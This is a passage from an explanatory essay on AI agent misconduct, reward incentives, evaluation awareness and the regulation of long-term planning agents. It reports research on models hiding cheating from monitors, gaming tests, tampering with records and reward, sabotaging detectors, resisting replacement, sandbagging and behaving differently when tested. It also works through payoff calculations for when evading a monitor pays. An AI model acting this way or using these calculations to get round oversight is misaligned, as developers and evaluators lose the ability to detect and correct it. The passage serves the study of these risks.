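On 11 September 2026, two months after the incident, Bengio published an account of why agents do such things, titled *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* He starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing. People with goals wrote that text, so the patterns a model reproduces carry some of those goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for reasoning its way to answers that a program can check, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways that are approved by human raters or by AI systems trained to predict those raters' judgments.

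Bengio argues that this process leads to several kinds of misconduct. Models flatter people because raters often prefer an agreeable answer to a true one. A model may resist replacement because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal, and because self-preservation is a constant theme in human writing. Agents with overlapping goals do better if they communicate, so they learn to coordinate. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve their goals, and he expects the misconduct to become more severe as capabilities increase unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

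He anticipates the objection that he is anthropomorphizing. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means it in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. Trial-and-error training produces a system that acts *as if* it wanted "whatever its training rewarded", even if it has no experience of wanting. He writes that after training, the system keeps behaving as if the rewards were still coming.

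This answers the worry about vocabulary but not Turner's point. The agent in the coin game behaved as if it were pursuing the right-hand side of the screen. An as-if description predicts well only if one has picked the right goal, and "whatever its training rewarded" can mean the grader's approval, the finished task or some habit that accompanied both. Bengio's second source of goals makes the right goal harder to identify. A model that tries to avoid replacement may be copying people or may have learned that survival helps it earn reward, and the behaviour looks much the same in both cases.

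### When breaking a rule pays

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Bengio, Metger and Baum, December 2026) analyses the incentives behind part of this explanation. Its agent receives a reward for accomplishing a mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects that it has violated a safety rule. Training favours violating the rule when doing so brings more expected reward, after penalties, than obeying it.

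One simple way to write this is to let *M* be the reward for the mission, *F* the penalty and *d* the chance that the monitor detects a violation. If the agent succeeds with probability *a* when it obeys the rules and *b* when it breaks them, breaking them pays when

(*b* − *a*)*M* > *dF*

Suppose the mission is worth 10 and the penalty is 20. The agent succeeds 40% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time if it breaks them, and the monitor catches 20% of violations. Obeying the rules is then worth 4 on average and breaking them is worth 5 (9 minus an expected penalty of 4), so training favours breaking them. The developer could reverse this by catching more than 25% of violations. But if further training makes the agent better at hiding violations and the monitor catches only 5% of them, breaking the rules is worth 8, and the penalty would have to exceed 100 to deter it. If the agent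 cannot complete the mission within the rules at all, obeying them is worth nothing, and with the original penalty the monitor would have to catch more than 45% of violations.

Bengio, Metger and Baum argue that an agent trained under such conditions may come to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people want, and that further training can then make it less safe. They also doubt that separate training in good behaviour will fix this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in only one of them. Similar incentives favour motivated reasoning, in which the agent convinces itself that a violation is acceptable. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports an experiment that gives this some support. As several models went through reinforcement learning, another model rated how genuine their reasoning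 was on a scale from 1 to 5. In every task, the models increasingly rationalised behaviour that contradicted their written principles.

Hochberg's mathematical model adds the choice between cheating openly and cheating in secret. Suppose that a successful cheat earns 1, cheating costs 0.05 in effort and hiding it costs another 0.05. The monitor catches 80% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating. On a task that the agent knows to be impossible, its average payoffs under different training schemes are:

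| What the agent does | No penalty | Detected cheating earns nothing | Same penalty, plus 0.70 for reporting that the task is impossible | No cheating earns anything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up silently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports the problem | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cheats openly | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Cheats in secret | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The penalty alone moves the agent from open cheating to hidden cheating. The monitor then raises fewer alarms, so the developer may believe that the agent has stopped cheating. The monitor would have to catch more than 90% of hidden cheating to make it worse for the agent than giving up. Hochberg cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, the reasoning model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention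 in its reasoning.

Rewarding honest reports works better in this example, and OpenAI has begun to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task. The developer then has to check some of the reports, or the agent may declare difficult tasks impossible. Removing the reward for every kind of cheating also works, but this requires finding the flaws that allow cheating, and developers usually look for those flaws with the same monitors that miss the hidden cases. Gans and Holden are more hopeful about penalties, because a developer can set an AI agent's penalty as high as it likes, whereas a court cannot fine people more than they own. They find that with high enough penalties, even rare audits can deter every type of agent, provided the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which runs will be audited.

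Better reward schemes could therefore prevent much of the misconduct of 2026, and a legislator might reasonably ask for them before asking for a ban. But all of these schemes depend on people controlling the reward. An agent that could take over the process that delivers its reward would also escape the penalty, so the schemes offer little protection against the agents that Cohen and his co-authors want to prohibit.

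### Experiments on reward-seeking and tampering

A model that tries to please its grader is hard to tell from one that tries to please its users, because a good grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, separated the two by changing what models believe about their graders. They started with copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at four points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They trained each copy further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one version of these documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and in the other version the preferences are reversed. If the model's style follows the grader's preference in both versions, it is favouring the grader over users.

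The researchers needed an opposing party because in early trials a model that learned what one authority liked often assumed that the others liked it too. To check the method, they trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, though the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of coding tasks.

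On average across 14 coding evaluations, copies of o3 from later in training sided with the grader more strongly than earlier copies. Training made comparatively little difference when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The researchers then tested a conflict that mattered more than coding style, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool but could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

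| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both cases the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late copy was honest when it believed that honesty would score well, so a test of its honesty might have given a reassuring result that depended entirely on what it believed about the grader. This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model attend to reward as such. It contradicts the strong form of the objection, that trained systems only ever have habits.

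The result may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its reinforcement learning, in which the effect did not appear. Olmo and o3 had different training, so both findings may be right. If they are, reward-seeking depends on how developers train a model, and they may be able to avoid it. The o3 copies also had not yet had the safety training a company would give a model before release.

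A simpler experiment in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification without being told to, while the other five cheated to satisfy the test in 88% of comparable episodes. When the experimenters added one sentence saying which should take priority, no model cheated in any of 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The cheating therefore appears to have come from unclear instructions, though the experiment cannot rule out that a reward-seeking model took the added sentence as information about what the grader would reward.

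Other experiments come closer to tampering. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put models under pressure to meet performance targets. In a hospital billing task, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview rewrote the programs that assigned billing codes and checked claims, so that more treatments qualified for higher payments. Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, had to raise patient satisfaction, and it changed the lowest scores in the records from 80–84 to 90–93. Both models had behaved properly when the instructions simply demanded the result. Like the agent with the sheet of paper, they changed the measurement instead of what it measured. However, their target came from the prompt and lasted for only one assignment.

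In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model would tamper with its own reward. They put a Claude model through a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, then gave it the chance to edit its reward function. It did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. In a later Anthropic study, which Hochberg describes, researchers told models how to cheat and then let them learn to do it in the real coding environments used to train Claude. When asked to write a program to detect such cheating, the main model tried to sabotage the program in 12% of trials. Sabotaging a detector could protect future as well as present cheating, so this is closer than the other results to an agent guarding its source of reward, although the researchers had deliberately taught the models to cheat.

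### From winning a task to keeping the reward

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes a position between Turner's and Bengio's. It attributes current misbehaviour mainly to poor incentives in training, especially on tasks that are hard to check. It argues that the models act on something like subconscious drives and heuristics, backed up by motivated reasoning, rather than pursuing coherent misaligned goals. The post still predicts an eventual catastrophe if nobody solves the problem. Its account of drives fits the mixed results well, because a model could be strongly inclined to do whatever passes the check, yet one clear sentence about priorities could still override that inclination.

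Cohen's argument assumes an agent that pursues reward over a long period, but the experiments barely test how long models pursue a goal. The o3 copies chose between keeping a promise and completing a task they could finish in a single session. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on one evaluation. A model that pursues only its current task might do serious harm to complete it, but it would have no reason to defend its score for years afterwards.

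However, the absence of any model that has permanently seized control of its reward is little evidence either way. Cohen predicts this only of agents that would probably succeed, and no present model could keep control of a company's computers against the people who run them. Developers might instead look for the motive before models gain the ability, by measuring whether training on longer tasks makes models give more weight to distant rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework that could help, by measuring which pressures in training make a given trait more common. The paper says qualitative arguments still dominate the field.

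## Why the authors say safety tests cannot clear these agents

Developers can safely measure how much weight a model gives to distant rewards while it is too weak to take control of anything. Cohen and his co-authors are concerned with a later stage, when an agent may be strong enough to take control and officials have to decide whether a company may build it. They sum up their *Science* article by saying that governance frameworks "should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested".

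### Real opportunities and staged ones

Suppose the owners of the shop want to know whether their agent would seize the payment software if it could. They could give it a real opportunity, with working passwords and nobody able to cut it off. If the agent is unsafe and capable enough, it seizes the software, and the owners find out too late to stop it. They could instead give it a copy of the software that affects nothing outside the test. This exposes an unsafe agent that mistakes the copy for the real thing, but an unsafe agent that can tell it is a copy will behave well.

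Osogami, who makes the same argument, points out that people also behave differently in job interviews and industrial product tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for instance, ran their full pollution controls during official emissions tests and emitted far more on the road. The fraud came to light after researchers measured the cars' exhaust in ordinary traffic, which they could do safely. Observing an agent able to take over under ordinary conditions would mean releasing it, which would be dangerous.

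As a compromise, the owners might leave the real payment software unlocked for an afternoon while keeping the power to reverse anything the agent does. But an agent with a long horizon has little reason to seize a reward that people can take back. If it leaves the software alone, the owners learn only that it judged this opportunity a bad one. Testing a less capable copy has the same weakness, since the copy may behave well only because it doesn't expect to succeed in seizing the reward.

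It's easier to test what an agent can do than what it would do. An agent that fails to break into a practice network probably cannot break into a similar real one, unless it failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Such tests could help officials identify which agents are capable of escaping, but not which of those are harmless.

### How much a pass is worth

Let *q* be the chance that an unsafe agent passes the test, and assume for now that a safe agent always passes. If officials start out thinking that the agent is as likely to be unsafe as safe, Bayes' rule gives

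P(unsafe | pass) = 0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.5) = *q* / (1 + *q*)

If safe agents always pass a test and unsafe agents pass 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that an agent is unsafe from 50% to 9%. If unsafe agents pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 47%. In general, the chance after a pass is *pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance before the test and *q* is the probability that an unsafe agent passes.

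| Chance that an unsafe agent passes (*q*) | Chance that an agent which passed is unsafe, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 9.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The starting probability matters as much as the test. Someone who initially thinks the agent has a 1% chance of being unsafe will still think so after a worthless test. The argument about testing therefore shows only that passing a test should do little to reassure anyone who was already worried. The reason to worry that capable LTPAs are dangerous has to come from the argument about incentives. The test officials need also depends on how much risk they will accept. If they start at 50% and will tolerate no more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agent is unsafe, they need a test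 that unsafe agents pass only about once in a thousand times.

Running more tests helps only if an unsafe agent might fail each one independently. Suppose one unsafe agent in five recognises every test that officials can devise, and the other unsafe agents pass each test 10% of the time. If an agent has a 50% chance of being unsafe before testing, passing one test reduces that chance to 22% and passing a second reduces it to 17%. Further tests reduce it very little, because nearly all the unsafe agents still passing are the ones that recognise every test.

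Safe agents may also fail safety tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may behave badly in a test because it realises that its simulated actions have no consequences. If safe agents pass only 70% of the time for this reason, while unsafe agents are careful and pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance that an agent is unsafe from 50% to 56%.

### A good record on weaker agents

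Developers can use past tests to estimate *q*, the chance that an unsafe agent passes, only if the next agent resembles the ones they tested. Suppose that over several years they deliberately train 300 unsafe agents, and staged opportunities expose every one of them. By a standard statistical rule, the developers could be 95% confident that *q* is below about 1% for similar agents. But if all 300 mistook the staged opportunity for a real one, the developers have not measured *q* for an agent that recognizes the staging, and it could be close to 1.

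Cohen expects years of successful tests to be weak evidence that these agents are safe. He told the Center for AI Policy it was "totally predictable" that a whole field of research based on such tests would be irrelevant to agents that can recognise a test.

He assumes an agent either can recognise tests or cannot. But the first models to recognise tests may do so only some of the time, mention it when they do, or behave no differently as a result. Testers would then have some warning before their methods stopped working.

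### Models that recognise tests

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. They also judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control.

Li and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They assembled 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models questions designed to reveal which kind each record was. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would earn 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its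 predecessors. However, the researchers had asked the models to look for signs of a test, which a model working on a task may not do unprompted.

Some models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in one set of experiments. They also cite the report, or system card, that Anthropic released with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows the rate of such remarks rising from 20% to 80% during training. The true rates of recognition may be higher, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator did not consider the results reliable.

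A model's recognition that it is being tested invalidates the test only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for such changes in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, by examining the model's internal states during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the test records, it found internal evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post about these results on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers cannot correct the test results for the effect.

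A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two Claude models in an environment that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2, released about two months after Fable 5.1, cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often kept cheating even when they were obviously being tested.

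Across a wider set of environments that tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first, peralice thought Anthropic might have solved the problem, but then found that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions and had cheated on an ordinary programming task that was not designed to tempt it. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, it is a small example of what Cohen predicted, because the older model's indifference to being tested did not reliably predict how its successor would behave. However, peralice noticed the change within days of the release, which is soon enough if people can still withdraw the model but would be too late if it could take over.

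Imperfect recognition also helps people, because an agent that can't be sure an opportunity is real has to consider that it might be a trap. Suppose the earlier agent, which has a horizon of 1,000 steps and earns 0.7 per step by cooperating, would succeed in 90% of real attempts at seizure. If an attempt during a test leads to permanent shutdown, the agent does better by cooperating whenever it puts the chance of a test above about 22%. Frequent, realistic tests could therefore keep an unsafe agent well behaved for a while, but they would not reveal that it was unsafe, and the protection would weaken as the agent got better at telling tests from real use.

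### What testing can still find

Failing a safety test is much stronger evidence of danger than passing one is of safety. If safe agents always pass, a single failure shows that an agent is unsafe. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and an experiment revealed reward-seeking in o3. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. A company that had stopped testing would have missed such warnings.

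Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple classifiers trained on this activity in six models could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A tester with this kind of access could give less weight to good behaviour when the model had recognised the test, or suppress the recognition and test again.

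Suppose an internal inspection flags 60% of unsafe agents, regardless of how well they behave, and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. An agent that has passed the behavioural test with *q* at 0.9 has a 47% chance of being unsafe, and a clean inspection would lower this to 27%. However, the 60% is invented, and nobody can measure the true figure for agents able to take over. Researchers would have to calibrate the inspection on weaker models, so Cohen's objection applies here too, though probably with less force, since an agent is likely to find its internal activity harder to control than its behaviour.

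### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took an early step towards deeper access by letting METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes.

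On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove some sensitive information.

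METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe what was missing, but outsiders still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

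OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). The terms below come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the announcements that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

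| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that existing tests missed | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. |
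| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without payment. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the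 relationships over time.

Even full access would solve only part of the problem. Apollo plans to ask whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' control, and whether models have attempted subversion during real work inside the company. Neither kind of evidence depends on how a model behaves in a test. But an unsafe agent waiting for a better chance to succeed would have a clean record at work, and people could misread the incentives in its training. Evaluators would learn most about agents that have already misbehaved or whose training gave them an obvious reason to.

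### A ban, a burden of proof or better tests

For the models of 2026, the dilemma is mainly a reason to build better tests. These models do not always recognise when they are being tested, and although wrongly passing one could lead to serious harm, people could still retrain or withdraw it. Tests that measure how often a model recognises testing are especially useful, because they show how far to trust the other results.

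For an agent that might be able to take over, the dilemma supports putting the burden of proof on the developer more directly than it supports a ban. It shows that good behaviour in tests is not enough to clear the agent, but other evidence might be, such as a proof about the agent's design or a reliable way of reading its goals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a suitable procedure, in which developers make specific claims about safety and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Legislators could make meeting the same burden of proof a condition of a licence.

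At present, a ban and a burden of proof would have much the same effect, because, if Cohen is right, no developer could meet the burden. If a developer later found a convincing way to meet it, that developer could go ahead, whereas a ban would make everyone wait for the law to change. But a ban would spare officials from having to judge complicated evidence under pressure from a company with billions of dollars at stake. Whether this outweighs the delay depends on how far one trusts the officials.

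The burden is heavier because the authors want the decision made before training, when there is no finished agent to inspect and no training record to read. A regulator could let training proceed in stages and examine the model after each one, but it would then have to use each weaker version to predict how the next would behave. It would have to stop training well below the level of capability at which it thought the agent could escape, and it would need evidence other than good behaviour to let training continue.

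### What would justify relaxing the ban

In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that people should not build systems that could escape human control if nobody can run valid safety tests on them. He would therefore accept a valid test. He would also allow advanced LTPAs once researchers could verify that such an agent would refuse an opportunity to escape, or had a theory of how to build one that would refuse. He said that researchers did not yet have even a roadmap for this.

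If researchers better understood which agents would take an opportunity to escape, lawmakers could narrow the ban to exempt more of the harmless ones, even if they were not ready to lift it. Cohen was "not so optimistic" that researchers could draw a very tight boundary, and he did not think governments could safely wait until they had.

He did not say how confident officials should be before they relax the rules, or who should decide. Higher confidence requires much stronger evidence. If officials start from even odds that an agent is safe, 99% confidence requires evidence that an unsafe agent would produce only about one time in 100, or about one time in 1,000 for 99.9% confidence.

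## Which systems count as long-term planning agents

Officials can put the burden of proof on developers of long-term planning agents (LTPAs) only if they can tell which systems qualify. In an interview with Cohen for the Center for AI Policy, Jakub Kraus restated the definition from the *Science* article. An LTPA is an algorithm "designed to produce plans" and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". Cohen raised no objection to it and said that a legislature could write it into law. He named RL agents with a long horizon as the central example in current research.

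Most definitions of an AI agent don't require a long horizon. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024, and only one requires an agent to achieve goals over "an extended period of time". The LTPA definition does require a long horizon, but it doesn't require the system to act, so a program that prints a plan for people to carry out could qualify.

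### Designed to produce plans

Officials could find out what a developer has designed by reading the training code, the list of training tasks, internal documents and advertisements. Today these would often be enough, because developers openly describe their products as agents for long tasks. A ban would give developers a reason to describe them differently. For example, the owners of an agent trained to maximize a shop's profit over a year could call it a pricing tool and say that nobody had asked it to plan.

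The dispute would be about whether "designed" refers to the developer's stated purpose or to the behavior rewarded in training. Officials would do better to look at the rewards, which are harder to disguise and exist before training starts. They also wouldn't have to establish what goal the finished agent had learned. By that test, the coin-collecting agent was designed to collect the coin, even though it learned to run to the right.

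Plans are easier to recognise in AlphaGo than in a coding agent, which may write a list of steps or take one step after another. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a brute-force method in which an agent makes a fresh plan whenever it learns something new. Such an agent may never follow any plan beyond its first few steps.

Osogami describes agents that work out a plan slowly and then retrain themselves to do similar tasks without planning. An agent running a shop could spend months working out how to ruin its rivals, and its developer could then sell a model that does the same thing without planning. If "produce plans" covered only planning at the moment of action, developers could avoid the ban by moving the planning into training.

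Planning can also happen outside the model. Osogami notes that a language model may solve individual subtasks while a separate program divides up the work and coordinates the results. Officials who examined only the model would miss the planner, so they would have to inspect the whole system.

### Preferring one plan to another for a given goal

A route planner's preferences are visible in its code, which calculates a journey time for each route and picks the shortest. With an RL agent, officials can read the rule that assigns reward. Many developers also train a *critic*, a second network that forecasts the final reward from the work so far, and adjust the agent to favour actions that turn out better than the critic forecast. These forecasts are close to what the definition means by "expects". But a finished agent normally runs without its critic, so its developer could argue that the agent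 expects nothing and merely produces a likely next step.

Officials could test that argument on a trained agent by offering it several pairs of plans that differ in how well they serve its goal. If it keeps choosing the plan that better serves the goal even when the wording and other details change, it prefers plans in the relevant sense. Before training, officials would have to rely on the reward.

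The more natural reading of "a given goal" is whatever goal somebody gives the agent. That covers both the one goal that programmers write into a chess program and the new goal that a general coding agent gets from every user. The coding agent's developer might say that it has no given goal, because its goal isn't fixed.

On that reading, a user can change a system's planning horizon by changing its goal, for example from "fix this bug", which takes an evening, to "maximise my shop's profit over the next five years". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly observe that the same model can have a very different profile as an agent depending on its tools and surroundings. Because the proposal restricts building LTPAs, officials would need to ask which goals the developer has trained and equipped the model to pursue, regardless of the goals its first customers give it.

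### A long time horizon

The definition doesn't specify how long a horizon has to be, or in what unit to measure it. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* counts noughts and crosses and Connect Four as very simple long-horizon tasks, because they require an ongoing process instead of a single answer. Counting decisions can mislead, because a horizon with more decisions may cover less time. A trading program that makes 1,000 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.999999 has a horizon of a million decisions, or about 17 minutes. A pension fund's program that makes one decision a month with a factor of 0.99 has a horizon of 100 decisions, or more than eight years.

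Calendar time is a better measure of a planning horizon than the number of decisions, because the proposal targets plans that accept losses now for gains much later. A law that counted decisions would cover a trading program that makes many decisions in a short time but miss a pension program that makes few decisions over many years.

They would also have to distinguish this horizon from a widely quoted measure of the same name. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. Suppose an agent takes two hours to build a checkout system that would take an engineer a week, and receives its reward on finishing. The job counts as a week's work on METR's scale, but the agent needs a planning horizon of only two hours. By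 contrast, a program that approves mortgages might decide in a second by predicting thirty years of repayments.

Working for a long time doesn't require looking far ahead. A coding agent might take 500 steps, each a response to the latest error message. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) distinguishes executing long tasks from agency in a stronger sense. It suggests examining whether a system can keep track of its situation, recover when something goes wrong, and judge when to stop.

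### Seven test cases

The verdicts below leave the capability threshold aside and assume that a horizon is long if consequences count for at least a month.

| System | Is it an LTPA? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess program | Usually no | It plans and prefers moves that lead to a win, but most games end within hours. In correspondence chess, where a game can last a year, the same program would meet the whole definition. |
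| Route planner | No | It ranks plans by journey time, and most journeys end the same day. |
| Model trained only to predict text | No | It can write out a plan, but it chooses words by how likely they are to come next, whether or not the plan would work. |
| Chatbot tuned on human ratings | No | Raters judge its replies soon after it writes them, so nothing that happens next month affects its reward. |
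| Coding agent trained by RL on tasks lasting hours | Not on the evidence of its training alone | It plans towards a given goal, but its reward arrives within hours. It would qualify if it pursued much longer goals in use. |
| The same model run as a team of short-lived agents | Yes, if a program directs the team towards a goal at least a month away | Notes and assignments carry the goal forward, so no single agent has to work for long. |
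| Trading system that maximises a fund's value over five years | Yes | It chooses today's trades for their effect on a distant result. A system that counted only each day's profit would not qualify. |

Small changes to a product can reverse some of these classifications. Cohen would exempt models that purely imitate people. But suppose a developer has such a model write 1,000 five-year plans for the shop, runs each plan through a simulator and keeps the most profitable. Osogami lists this technique, called best-of-N sampling, among the simple ways to control a language model from outside. The model still only imitates people, but the combined program is an LTPA because it selects plans by their results over five years. A chatbot's classification would also change if its owner rewarded it for every month that a customer kept paying.

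In the team's view, whether a system counts as a long-term planning agent (LTPA) depends on who or what does the long-term planning. Suppose sixty agents work one after another for 12 hours each, thirty days in all, to increase a shop's profit. If a human manager reads each agent's report and decides what the next agent should do, the manager is the long-term planner. If a program makes those decisions, the program and its agents together form an LTPA.

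Some teams of agents have no obvious boundary. Osogami points out that one agent may use results that another stored earlier, perhaps without knowing where they came from. OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and a lawyer could describe them as one system or as about 1,200 separate ones.

### How developers train agents for long tasks

Coding agents typically receive their reward only after a long series of actions, such as searching files and running programs (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Before the Rollout Ends*). *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to train agents with this kind of delayed reward. The models it tested could process only 64,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. When a model began to run out of room, it summarized its goal, progress, unsolved errors and likely next steps,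 then continued from the summary and its most recent steps. It could do this up to three times per task. At the end, the training software rewarded everything the model had written, including the summaries, according to whether the model had completed the task correctly.

The researchers set the discount factor, γ, to 1, so the final result counted the same however many steps it took to reach. The horizon formula, 1/(1 − γ), would then give infinity. But no reward arrives after the task ends, so training gives the agent a horizon no longer than the rest of the task.

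Li, Hou and colleagues' method treats the stretches of work between an agent's summaries as parts of one long task, although a developer might argue that each summary starts a new, short one. Treating the stretches separately in the calculation would have made the final result seem closer to early actions than it was, so the researchers corrected for this. The summaries also affect the outcome. When the researchers changed only the model that wrote them, the agent's success rate on a set of real software problems ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

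The method has since been used in training GLM-5.2, a large open model. *AutoCompact* (2026) takes a similar approach, but trains the agent to decide when to summarise. The agent keeps the original task in view throughout, and its reward again depends on final success.

Training agents on much longer tasks is harder. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If training needs 1,000 consecutive rounds, it would take about five and a half months with four-hour tasks and 83 years with month-long tasks. Developers can overlap some rounds, but they can't easily train an agent directly on the real results of year-long projects.

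### Long-term planning from short training

A developer can get around this difficulty with a simulator. If the simulator runs a year of the shop's business in ten minutes, an agent can learn to plan for the year in ten-minute runs. Officials would therefore have to look at the period the simulation covers as well as how long each run takes.

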